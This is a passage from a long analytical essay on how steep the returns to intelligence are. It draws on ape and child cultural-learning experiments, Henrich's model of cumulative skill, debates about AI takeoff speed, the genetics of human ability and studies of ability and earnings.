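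Live Science's *Why Chimps Didn't Invent Computers* reports that one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage of the puzzle after about 30 hours, and that her solution didn't seem to spread. No capuchin reached that stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members solved the whole puzzle within two and a half hours. The children explained the solution to one another, copied one another's moves and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help tended to get further. Science News' *Kids flex cultural muscles* adds that the chimpanzees copied one another at the first stage but not at the later ones.

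Dean's team inferred that teaching, imitation and generosity made the difference, but their experiment had no children working alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* adds that comparison and reports that children can reach the last stage without help. The box therefore measured individual ability as well as cooperation, so the gap between the species on it can't be attributed to culture alone. The rewards also differed, with the apes working for food and the children for stickers. Victoria Horner, one of the critics of the 2007 study, asked in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* whether children would have shared candy so easily.

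More recent work suggests that apes can learn more from each other than previously thought. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) left a puzzle box with two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees, and none worked out how to operate it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill by watching. Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill socially that they did not invent themselves, an ability many researchers had thought was probably specific to humans.

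Chimpanzees still fail to learn harder skills. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) reports that four chimpanzees saw people strike sharp flakes from stones under six conditions, up to full demonstrations, and none learned to do it. The sample was very small, and all the animals were adults. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, warn against using results from deprived or traumatized captives to set the upper limit of what apes can do. They write that hardly anyone now denies that apes have cultures. The remaining dispute is over which kinds of social learning maintain those cultures, and whether human culture needs a special kind.

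Chimpanzees also reason better than earlier tests suggested. In an experiment published by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues in 2025, chimpanzees in Uganda chose between two boxes after getting evidence about where the food was. They tended to switch if they later got stronger evidence for the other box, and to keep their first choice if the later evidence was weaker. Tracking the strength of one's reasons is close to what people mean by thinking rationally, yet no chimpanzee society has anything like science.

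Humans may be good at social learning partly because babies' bodies develop slowly, and not necessarily because humans have a better learning algorithm. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses this proposal, which comes from Kliesch. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore by itself, whereas a human baby is mentally alert for months before it can go anywhere. Kliesch suggests that the baby therefore watches the adults who carry it, and that the habit of learning from people lasts.

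### Exchanging brains and knowledge

A cleaner experiment would give human knowledge to an ape and withhold it from a person, and people have come close to doing the first. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son. For a while Gua obeyed more spoken commands than the boy did, but she never learned to talk. Decades later the bonobo Kanzi grew up at a laboratory where people spoke to him constantly. In a test published in 1993, he responded correctly to 72 per cent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. The girl would go on to read and do arithmetic, but Kanzi's comprehension never got far beyond that level. A human upbringing therefore improves an ape's abilities noticeably, but only up to a limit.

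Nobody can ethically deprive a child of culture, but some deaf children have grown up without a language they could perceive. Nicaragua began bringing such children together in schools in the late 1970s. They arrived with only the gestures they used at home, but within a few years they had made a new sign language, and younger children who joined later made its grammar richer. Captive apes living together have not created a language. The children can't have copied theirs from anyone, so an inherited ability must have contributed a great deal.

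Ordinary adults do much worse without the right knowledge. The explorers Burke and Wills were capable men who lacked local knowledge, and in 1861 they starved in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but without the full preparation that removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

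These cases show why the question in percentages has no single answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that achievement comes to the following:

| | Without accumulated knowledge | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee brain | 1 | 2 |
| Human brain | 4 | 1,000 |

The gap is 999 units. If the chimpanzee gets a human brain first and the knowledge afterwards, the brain seems to add 3 units and the knowledge 996. If the order is reversed, the knowledge adds 1 unit and the brain 998. Whichever comes second accounts for nearly all of the gap, because neither adds much without the other. AI forecasters need to know how much more a slightly better brain would achieve with the same knowledge, which the table doesn't show.

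MacLean (2016) makes a related distinction between explaining what culture did for human thinking and explaining how humans came to be so cultural. He quotes the view that a person who grew up without culture would have skills that differed "perhaps a little, but not very much" from those of other great apes. Even if that view is right, it doesn't explain how humans came to be so cultural. Learning from others and learning alone may also not be separate abilities. According to *Social learning and evolution*, animals that get better at learning from others also get better at learning alone, and species that are good at one tend to be good at the other. Evolution could then have raised individual intelligence because culture made it more useful.

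### Henrich's model of growing and shrinking skill

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of when a group's skill grows from one generation to the next. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than the expert, but a few do better, through luck or insight. Henrich describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the upper side. The curve's peak is below the expert's skill by an amount *a*, which is how much a typical learner loses in copying. The curve's width, *b*, measures how much the learners' guesses about the technique vary.

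Two properties of this curve give the result. The best of N people is on average b ln N above the group's mean. And the mean of the curve is 0.577b above its peak, so the average learner ends up a − 0.577b below the expert. The next generation's mean therefore starts from the old one, gains b ln N by copying the best person, and loses a − 0.577b through imperfect copying:

change in mean skill per generation = −a + b(e + ln N)

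Skill grows only if N is larger than exp(a/b − e), where e is about 0.577. This threshold is about 1,670 learners when a/b = 8 and about 4,550 when a/b = 9. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the threshold by 2.7. The table shows these thresholds and the change in skill per generation in a group of 3,000.

| a/b | Learners needed for growth | Change in a group of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 12,400 | −1.42b |
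| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.42b |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.58b |
| 7 | about 620 | +1.58b |

In this group, a modest improvement in copying, from 9 to 8, turns slow loss into growth that can continue as long as the conditions last. After a hundred generations, the better copiers have gained 58b and the others have lost whatever they could lose. The two groups then differ slightly in ability but enormously in achievement. The next equal improvement, from 8 to 7, adds 1b per generation, the same as the first. So the model has a single threshold, with ordinary returns beyond it. Returns to population are weaker still, since doubling the number of learners adds 0.69b per generation.

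Henrich devised the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Its people later seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and when Europeans arrived they had much simpler equipment than the people across the strait. Henrich suggests that about 4,000 islanders were too few to maintain the harder skills. With a/b = 9, a connected population of 10,000 gains 0.79b per generation, and an isolated one of 4,000 loses 0.13b. Easier skills, with a lower a, would survive in both.

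### Tests of the model

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. However, Mark Collard and colleagues found that population size didn't predict the complexity of hunter-gatherers' toolkits, while the risk of running out of food did. Chimpanzees may show a related effect. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues reported in 2024 that chimpanzee populations using sets of several tools tended to have genetic links with one another, possibly because migrating females carried the techniques between them.

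Laboratory results are also mixed. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The larger groups were better at retaining the knowledge of how to make the net, which was the more complicated item. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues then ran chains of ten generations in which each person learned an image-editing task from either one or five predecessors. Skill rose over the generations among those who had five teachers. But in 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues found that people building paper aeroplanes did not benefit from access to more predecessors, and argued that a larger population can inhibit cumulative culture.

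In the most thorough critique, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the effect of population size depends on learners finding and copying the best person in the group. If children copy a parent or a random neighbour, the b ln N term disappears and mean skill changes by −a + 0.577b, which is negative at any of the values above, whatever the population size. They also argued that the surveys of living societies don't support the theory as a whole, and that archaeologists have no reliable figures for the size of prehistoric populations. Henrich and several co-workers replied that the theory depends on the number of people who share information, which a head count of one camp or tribe doesn't measure.

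Vaesen's first point is mathematically correct. If each learner can compare k people before choosing whom to copy, the gain depends roughly on ln k, so a village of 5,000 in which everyone learns from an uncle is no better off than a village of fifty. The model still shows that growth in knowledge can be very sensitive to how well people copy and how well they choose whom to copy, but not that human technology actually took off this way.

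### Stone tools and growth modes

Stone tools are the longest record of what hominids knew. The oldest known are about 3.3 million years old. The handaxe, a stone worked on both faces, appeared about 1.8 million years ago, and hominids made it for well over a million years. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the distinct steps needed to make tools from different periods. Until about 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used no more steps than untrained people or other primates do. Tools then took four to seven steps to make until about 600,000 years ago, after which some took as many as eighteen. Paige and Perreault think this last rise marks the beginning of cumulative culture.

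The cultural argument would be stronger if this record separated the effects of knowledge and brain growth more clearly. According to Gingerich, brains grew in the period when handaxes appeared and again from about 700,000 years ago, so the rise to eighteen steps came while brains were growing. The effects are easier to separate at two other times. Between these two periods of growth, hominids with much larger brains than an ape's made much the same tools for hundreds of thousands of years. And in the last 50,000 years, people went from stone blades to spacecraft while average brain volume fell slightly.

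Hanson (2000) extends the record to the present and finds that long-run growth looks like a few periods of steady exponential growth, or "growth modes", each much faster than the one before.

| Period | What Hanson measured | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal evolution | size of the largest brains | about 34 million years |
| Hunting and gathering | human population, in place of output | about 230,000 years |
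| Farming | estimated world output | about 900 years |
| Industry | world output | about 15 years |

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry. Larger brains drove neither change, so something other than brain size can produce very large gains within a species. The first row measures brains and the others measure people or output, so the first two rows aren't directly comparable. The early figures are also rough, and output grew partly because there were more people to produce it. Another speed-up on the same scale would make output double every three weeks to three months, somewhat faster than Hanson has forecast.

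### Culture as a gain that comes only once

Several writers conclude that the jump from apes to humans is weak evidence about AI. *Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the 2007 test results. It argues that chimpanzees were stuck because they had neither the skill to learn from culture nor a culture worth learning from. Without a stock of knowledge, selection hardly favoured the skill, and without the skill the stock never grew. Once the human line had a little of both, each increased the other. A language model, by contrast, has the internet's vast stock of knowledge from the beginning, and that stock stays roughly the same size until AI adds much to it. The post therefore predicts that language models will get steadily better at using it.

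Pope quantifies the same idea. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it does so about 1.2 billion times in a generation of twenty years, while natural selection acts once. If people now pass on even one ten-thousandth of that learning, culture advances about a hundred thousand times faster than genes. The calculation assumes that one adjustment in a brain is equivalent to one round of selection across a whole species, and nobody can check that assumption. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture still advances about a hundred times faster.

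Pope doubts that AI research has a comparable untapped resource, partly because training runs grow so fast. Developers train each new model from scratch, which discards the computing used to train its predecessors. But if each model uses ten times as much computing as the last, all the earlier ones together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so recovering all of it would make little difference. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems speed up AI research or gather new data for their own training, though he expects either to bring a smaller relative jump than culture did.

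Vinding calls language and cumulative technology steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. People already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could improve the predictions only slightly, and nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time. He also observes that the leap in human abilities happened mostly between early humans and modern ones, through a process in and around many brains. If so, there is no reason to expect an improvement inside one machine to produce a similar leap.

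The claim that humans made a one-time step to shared knowledge is convincing, but whether later steps must be smaller depends on what one measures. Newton's laws of 1687 already predicted most planetary motion well, and later physics has improved those predictions only a little, but in the same period people built engines, antibiotics and nuclear weapons. Chimpanzees also have some shared knowledge, since they have cultures and can learn skills they did not invent.

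### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's first reply is that knowledge is no use to a mind that can't learn it, as in his example of chimpanzees and linear algebra. Gua and Kanzi support this, because both lived surrounded by human knowledge and learned only a small part of it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo adds that parrots can form words but still have nothing like a simple language, so the obstacle to language isn't just one missing physical skill. The cultural explanation therefore needs an inherited difference in the capacity to learn, which a limited number of genetic changes presumably produced.

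The failure of chimpanzees to use a library at all defeats the extreme version of the cultural view, on which human and ape minds are much the same and history explains the gap. It is less effective against Henrich's version, which is the one that matters for forecasting. In his model, too, a small improvement in minds has an enormous result, because it crosses a threshold. To argue for steep returns above the human level, Yudkowsky needs evidence that a mind somewhat better than a person's would get far more out of the same libraries than people do, and the chimpanzees' failure isn't evidence of that.

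His second reply is that people may be barely past the threshold of sharing. They pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and each learner has to rebuild it from the beginning. In the example of a hundred million thinkers, going from 1 per cent sharing to perfect sharing still multiplied the total by a hundred. That is small next to the first gain, but it would transform the world if a group of AI systems achieved it within a few years. The example shows that better sharing could bring a large second gain, but not whether it would, because nobody knows how much of other people's thinking a person uses.

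Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for culture, while developers do select for usefulness. This is relevant to both replies, because if developers see that systems are worth more when they share knowledge better, they will improve the sharing step by step, so a second gain doesn't have to come all at once.

### Whether AI trained on human text already has the gain

In a few months of training, a language model acquires more written knowledge than any person could read in a lifetime. It already has the shared knowledge that cumulative culture gave people, as Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept. A small improvement in ability took the human line from no stock of shared knowledge to a large one, but a language model starts with that stock, so this source of steep returns is mostly in the past. Machines may still gain from learning practical skills that people seldom write down,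 such as the feel of striking a flake from a stone.

Training gives an AI model the stock of shared knowledge, but not the process by which people add to it. Developers copy a model by copying a file, so no skill is lost between "generations", as Henrich argues happened in Tasmania. But perfect copying also adds no skill, because in Henrich's terms a (the loss in copying) and b (the variation among learners) are both zero. Progress needs copies that try different things and a way to tell which attempt was best. A developer can arrange this where software can check the answer, as with a proof or a program. If attempts vary as Henrich's learners do, the best of a thousand beats the average one by 6.9b, and the best of a million by 13.8b, so a thousand times as many attempts only doubles the gain. Where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, the problem is the same one Vaesen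 raised about people, who may not know whom to copy.

Copies of an AI model still mostly don't share what they learn in use. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so what one copy works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless the copy leaves notes or the developer trains a later model on the record. In Pope's account, what animals learned was similarly lost when they died. If developers found an efficient way to merge the experience of millions of copies into one model, the result could be a second cultural gain. Pope's reason for doubting a large jump applies less well here, because he compares the compute spent on successive training runs, and experience gained in use is a separate resource. But developers already train models on records of successful attempts, so they have begun to get this gain. How much remains depends on how much of the discarded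 experience is new.

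## What differences among people show

Comparing adults within one country avoids some of the confusion of comparing people with apes, because these adults have brains of the same general design and grow up with much the same shared knowledge. Yet a few of them transform physics while others struggle to read. These comparisons are weak evidence about how quickly AI could cross the human range, the span from the weakest to the best human performance at a task. They are better evidence about what extra ability is worth, because psychologists and economists can follow people with known test scores for decades.

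### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky writes in *My Childhood Role Model* that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He prefers a scale on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He points out that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, compares any genetic differences between them to engine tweaks, and says a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When Yudkowsky showed this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

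According to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, people will have ample time to see powerful AI coming if the distance between the village idiot and Einstein on the scale of intelligence is long. If it is short, an AI that reaches the village idiot's level should surpass Einstein soon afterwards.

The distance Yudkowsky means is the difference between two brain designs. To forecast from it, one must also assume that an engineer can produce a small difference between two brains with little effort.

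### Damaged copies of a good design

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects the assumption that a machine at the low end of human ability must therefore be close to the top. The smartest people may have better copies of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which reach a few hundred miles per hour while others barely crawl. A rocket car that crawls because of a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car, so repairing it takes an afternoon. Getting from the first slow car to a rocket car takes something like two centuries. An enthusiast building a car from scratch would therefore be wrong to conclude from the yard that a car that can do two miles per hour will soon go as fast as the fastest ones there.

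Grace also gives the extreme case of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed dead people's abilities long ago but did not then quickly surpass living people's. A reader objected that dead brains lack what matters most, electrical activity. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can look alike but differ in what makes them work.

In people, harmful mutations could do the damage. Every child has some new ones, and selection removes them only gradually, so everybody carries a stock of slightly harmful variants, called the mutation load. A simple model shows how widely this can spread people out. Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per person, and suppose that each reduces its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s. The stock stops growing when selection removes as many variants as mutation adds, which happens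 when the average person carries U/s of them. If people inherit the variants independently, the number varies from person to person with a standard deviation of √(U/s). If each variant lowers ability by d, the standard deviation of ability is

d √(U/s)

With invented values of 1 for U and 0.1 per cent for s, people carry 1,000 harmful variants on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. If each variant lowers IQ by half a point, the standard deviation of IQ is about 16 points, close to the 15 that test designers use by convention. The formula does not include how hard it is to design a better brain, so people would differ just as much whether the next real improvement took an engineer a day or a thousand years.

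Grace says the spread would still be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing an improvement of the same size. She also allows that other causes may contribute to the spread, in which case the spread is some evidence that improvement is easy. But that evidence is weak if mutation load alone could well have produced it.

Mutation load also implies that people could be more capable than today's best. In the invented example, someone with none of the 1,000 variants would score 500 points above average, or about 32 standard deviations, if the effects kept adding up. The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. Nobody knows whether the effects would add up that far, and no test measures scores that high.

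The reader who objected to the comparison with dead brains also suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of a design that developers already had. Grace replied that the best current AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that developers working so hard on it are unlikely to leave an easily fixed fault in place. Her answer is weaker if Ngo is right that developers poorly understand how their networks work, because they could then miss such a fault for years.

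### Rival explanations for the width of the human range

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander objects that mutation load explains why people differ, but not why those differences are so large compared with the differences between species. The gap between a mouse and an average person seems much greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein, yet chess programs took decades to improve from the level of poor human players to that of the best. He considers three other explanations.

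Human brains may be built for tasks such as swinging through trees, and may have to imitate a general-purpose computer very inefficiently to play chess. Alexander compares this to a girl whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator runs at a couple of operations per second, however fast the machine is. On this account, a bad chess player uses almost none of the brain's power and a master uses a good deal of it. But Alexander acknowledges that this can't be the whole explanation. Driving mostly requires recognizing objects and moving around them, which brains do well without any imitation, yet when he wrote in 2017, self-driving cars had still been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

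AI may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls within the human range. Alexander was surprised that the average fell there so often. One of his readers replied that people don't race computers at tasks such as compiling spreadsheets, because they only hold contests in which both sides have a chance.

Finally, the human range may really be enormous. Alexander imagines a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Mutation load could then spread people over 150 points, and a steadily improving AI would spend most of its time within the human range, which makes a sudden leap past people less likely. But if evolution covered so much of the scale so quickly, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen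 bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger.

Practice also widens the range of performance on any particular task. A grandmaster beats a beginner mainly because of thousands of hours of study, which the beginner could also have done. In 2023 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million observations of students using educational software. The stronger half started at about 75 per cent correct and the weaker half at about 55 per cent, but students learned at very similar rates, about 2.5 percentage points per practice opportunity. The software gave them immediate feedback on well-defined skills, so the result may not extend to original research. For school subjects, though, it suggests that much of the range in performance comes from differences in what students have already learned.

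### Common variants and rare harmful ones

Grace wrote that knowing more about the causes of human variation would allow a stronger conclusion. Geneticists have since learned much more about these causes. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the genomes and test scores of 269,867 people and found 205 regions where common variants were associated with intelligence. Each variant has a tiny effect. Together, common variants account for about a fifth of the differences in scores, while in twin studies the estimate for all genes is half or more.

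Rare variants probably account for part of the remainder. David Hill and colleagues studied about 20,000 members of Scottish families, also in 2018, and attributed over half of the genetic variation in intelligence to variants that studies of unrelated people had largely missed. In 2023 Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues searched the protein-coding genes of 485,930 adults and found eight in which rare variants had large effects on cognitive function. The balance between rare and common variants is still uncertain. In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues used whole genomes to study 34 human traits and found that common variants explained, on average, more than three times as much variation as rare ones, but many of those traits are unrelated to thinking.

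Selection against harmful variants should make the variants with the largest effects the rarest. In 2018, Jian Zeng and colleagues found this pattern in 23 of 28 traits, including years of education. This supports Grace's view that selection is continually removing damage.

The comparison with a broken fuel tank fits severe disability best. Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues reported in 2016 that the siblings of people with severe intellectual disability had about average IQs, as one would expect if a single accident, such as a new mutation, had caused the disability. The siblings of people with mild disability scored well below average, which suggests that mild disability is the low end of ordinary variation. The gap between an average person and a gifted one probably comes from thousands of small differences, few of which would count as breakages.

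A general fault also can't easily explain why talents are so specific. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that poorer connections or less efficient neurons throughout the brain should make someone worse at nearly everything. People who score well on one mental test do tend to score well on others, but many people who are brilliant in several fields are bad at mathematics. Mutation load can explain this only if many of the variants affect particular faculties.

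Grace's main objection still holds despite these findings. Thousands of small genetic variants already in the population can make one person much cleverer than another, even if none of them is the kind of design improvement an AI developer needs.

### Brain volume and test scores

People also differ in brain size, so researchers can test directly whether larger brains go with more ability. Alexander compares a sample of 46 American men, whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, with chimpanzees, whose brains range from 275 to 500. He says the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. His figures don't quite support this, since the first gap is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is between 550 and 775. The largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, and the smallest is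 at least 2.1 times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Brain volume correlates weakly with test scores. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, along with signs that journals had favoured stronger results. Gideon Nave and colleagues avoided that problem in 2019 by publishing their plan before analysing the brain scans of 13,608 British adults. They found a correlation of 0.19, so volume accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in scores.

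Wealthier families might have children with both larger brains and better schooling, which would produce a correlation even if volume had no effect. James Lee and colleagues therefore compared siblings in 2019. Among 1,022 people with brain scans, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698, the correlation using head circumference was 0.19. So differences between families can't explain the whole link, although a gene that affects both brain volume and some other feature of the brain still could.

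Suppose someone extends this relationship to the fourfold difference between human and chimpanzee brains. The standard deviation of human brain volume is about 10 per cent, so on a logarithmic scale a fourfold increase is

ln 4 / ln 1.1 ≈ 14.5 standard deviations

With a correlation of 0.2, each standard deviation of volume predicts 0.2 standard deviations of IQ, or 3 points. The fourfold increase therefore predicts a gain of about 44 points, which would take an average person from 100 to 144. About one person in 600 already scores that high with a brain of fairly ordinary size. Measured in IQ points, returns to brain volume look far from steep.

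The calculation illustrates how weak the relationship is among people, but it doesn't predict what a brain four times as large would do. Almost nobody is more than three standard deviations from the average, so the calculation mostly extrapolates across sizes that no living person has. The estimate also depends on the scale. A chimpanzee's brain is 75 per cent smaller than a person's, which is only 7.5 standard deviations if sizes are subtracted rather than compared on a logarithmic scale, and the predicted gap is then about 22 points. If better tests raised the correlation to 0.4, the logarithmic estimate would double to 87. An IQ score is a measure of a person's rank among other people, so a gap of 44 points between two species has no clear meaning.

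The same calculation gives chimpanzees an IQ of 56. People with that IQ can usually talk in sentences, and many learn some reading, but no chimpanzee does either. The slope found among people is therefore much too shallow to explain the difference between species. Either brain size has a larger effect across the gap between chimpanzees and people than it does among people, or the brain's design and what people learn from one another matter a great deal. We can't tell which from the correlation.

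### Exceptional ability and achievement

The longest record of what very high ability leads to comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. He gave the SAT, an exam for college applicants, to children aged about twelve or thirteen, because ordinary school tests were too easy to separate the best from the very good. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later led the study.

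Higher ability goes with greater career success even among children in the top 1 per cent of ability. In 2005 Wai, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 1,975 people from this group twenty years after they were tested. Those in the top quarter of the group were several times as likely as those in the bottom quarter to have tenure at a leading American university. The two quarters differ by about 11 IQ points on average if scores follow the usual bell curve. In 2008 Park and colleagues found that even among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores at thirteen were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

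The most able people achieved the most. Of 320 participants who had scored in the top one in 10,000, 44 per cent had doctorates by age 38. In 2016, Matthew Makel and colleagues checked this with 259 equally able people from a separate programme and found that 37 per cent had doctorates and 9 per cent had patents by age 40. Many of these people had received special courses and encouragement as children, which may have helped them.

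Inventors in Finland show a similar pattern across the whole range of ability. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) cites a study in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

A proportionate effect of ability can produce ratios this large when the outcome depends on passing a high threshold. Suppose a person's success depends on ability and on other factors such as luck and effort, its correlation with ability is 0.5, and tenure goes to anyone whose success is more than three standard deviations above average. Someone of average ability for the bottom quarter of the top 1 per cent then has a 1.8 per cent chance of tenure, and someone of average ability for the top quarter has a 4.7 per cent chance. The more able person is 2.6 times as likely to get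 tenure, even though expected success rises linearly with ability.

Output can also rise steeply. The physicist William Shockley argued in 1957 that a scientist's rate of publication is the product of about eight abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognizing a result and persevering. A scientist who is 50 per cent better at each would publish about 25 times as much. These returns would be steep, but they require improvement in every ability at once, since someone 50 per cent better at only one would publish only 50 per cent more.

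### The disputed plateau among top earners

Earnings data cover far more people than patent data. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) followed 59,387 Swedish men for eleven years around the age of forty. The men had taken cognitive tests for compulsory military service at eighteen or nineteen. Higher earners generally had higher test scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability". Occupational prestige followed a similar but weaker pattern. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated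 to their cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023).

Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests and found no plateau. The two countries' graphs look very similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, but the Finnish line then gets steeper. He later added Norway in a study with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, which covers more than 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, and the line was again steepest at the top.

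The steeper line doesn't by itself show that returns to ability increase. Percentiles compress the extremes, so earnings rise much more from the 90th percentile to the top percentile than from the 80th to the 90th. The last column below shows the average test percentiles expected if ability and earnings both followed bell curves and had a straight-line relationship with a correlation of 0.4.

| Earnings percentile | Average test percentile in Finland | Expected from a straight line |
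|---|---|---|
| 80th | 60 | 60 |
| 90th | 68 | 65 |
| Top percentile | 80 | 78 |

The straight line reproduces most of the Finnish steepening. It fits less well in the bottom 40 per cent, where average ability hardly changes with earnings. Terviö thinks the dip at the very bottom is partly a recording problem, because able men who are ill or living abroad can appear in the data with almost no income.

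The Swedish plateau is then the result that needs explaining, and chance is unlikely to explain it. The top 1 per cent contains only about 590 men, as Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) points out, but that is enough to estimate their average score to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. The main analyses for Sweden and Finland both used earnings at about 35 to 45, which counts against the suggestion by the blogger persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage of their careers, when ability matters less for pay.

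A more promising explanation is that Keuschnigg and colleagues counted only wages, while some of the highest earners may take much of their income as dividends or capital gains. *The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) found that, among Swedish men, one standard deviation more cognitive ability goes with about 22 per cent higher earnings from work but about 80 per cent higher capital income. The gap is smaller when brothers are compared, but ability still predicts capital income more than twice as strongly as earnings. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the plateau. Finnish tax rules also encourage people to shift income from wages to capital, and Terviö could not think of a mechanism that would affect only Sweden.

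Even a real plateau would not prove that extra ability stops raising income. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the ability of people with a given income, whereas returns depend on the income of people with a given ability. If luck decides who becomes extremely rich, the richest will have only moderately high scores, even if each extra point improves everybody's chances. In the Finnish data, men's average earnings rank rises almost linearly between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, then slightly faster. By contrast, *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* cites an analysis in which earnings in Sweden rose fastest with ability among the lowest scorers, and at a similar rate across the rest of the range.

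The size of the effect is more informative than the dispute over its shape. If earnings are 22 per cent higher for each additional standard deviation of ability across the whole range, a man three standard deviations above average earns about 1.8 times as much as an average man. About one in 740 people reach that level. Pay is an imperfect measure of achievement, since Einstein's salary didn't reflect the value of relativity. But differences in ability among people generally bring moderate differences in pay, far smaller than the difference between building cities and not building them.

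### Steep rewards without steep output

Job performance seems to rise roughly in proportion to cognitive ability. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in a paper on childhood cognitive ability and adult finances, cite a review that found a curved relationship in only 5 to 6 per cent of studies of job performance. Pay can rise faster than output because employers and customers often care about how people rank against one another.

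Two hypothetical engineers compete for a single £100,000 contract. One engineer's designs are on average 1 per cent better, but the quality of each engineer's work varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The better engineer wins about 76 per cent of the time and can expect £76,000, while the other can expect £24,000. A 1 per cent advantage in output thus brings about three times the expected reward. With a 3 per cent advantage, the better engineer would win 98 per cent of the time, although the customer would still get a design only slightly better than the loser's.

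The economist Sherwin Rosen described a related effect in 1981. When one performer can serve a huge audience through recordings, listeners have little reason to buy the second-best version, so a slightly better singer can earn many times as much. Company size can have the same effect on managers' pay. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that replacing the chief executive of the 250th-largest American firm with the most talented one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016 per cent. The top executive was paid about six times as much as the 250th, because even a tiny percentage of a very large company's value is a lot of money.

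Steep rewards of this kind still matter to whoever competes for them. A firm whose AI is slightly better than its rivals' could win most of a market, as the most productive software copies do in Shulman's example, while producing little more than its rivals would have. Anyone who judged the AI by the firm's profits would greatly overestimate how much more it could achieve than the rivals' AIs.

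## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

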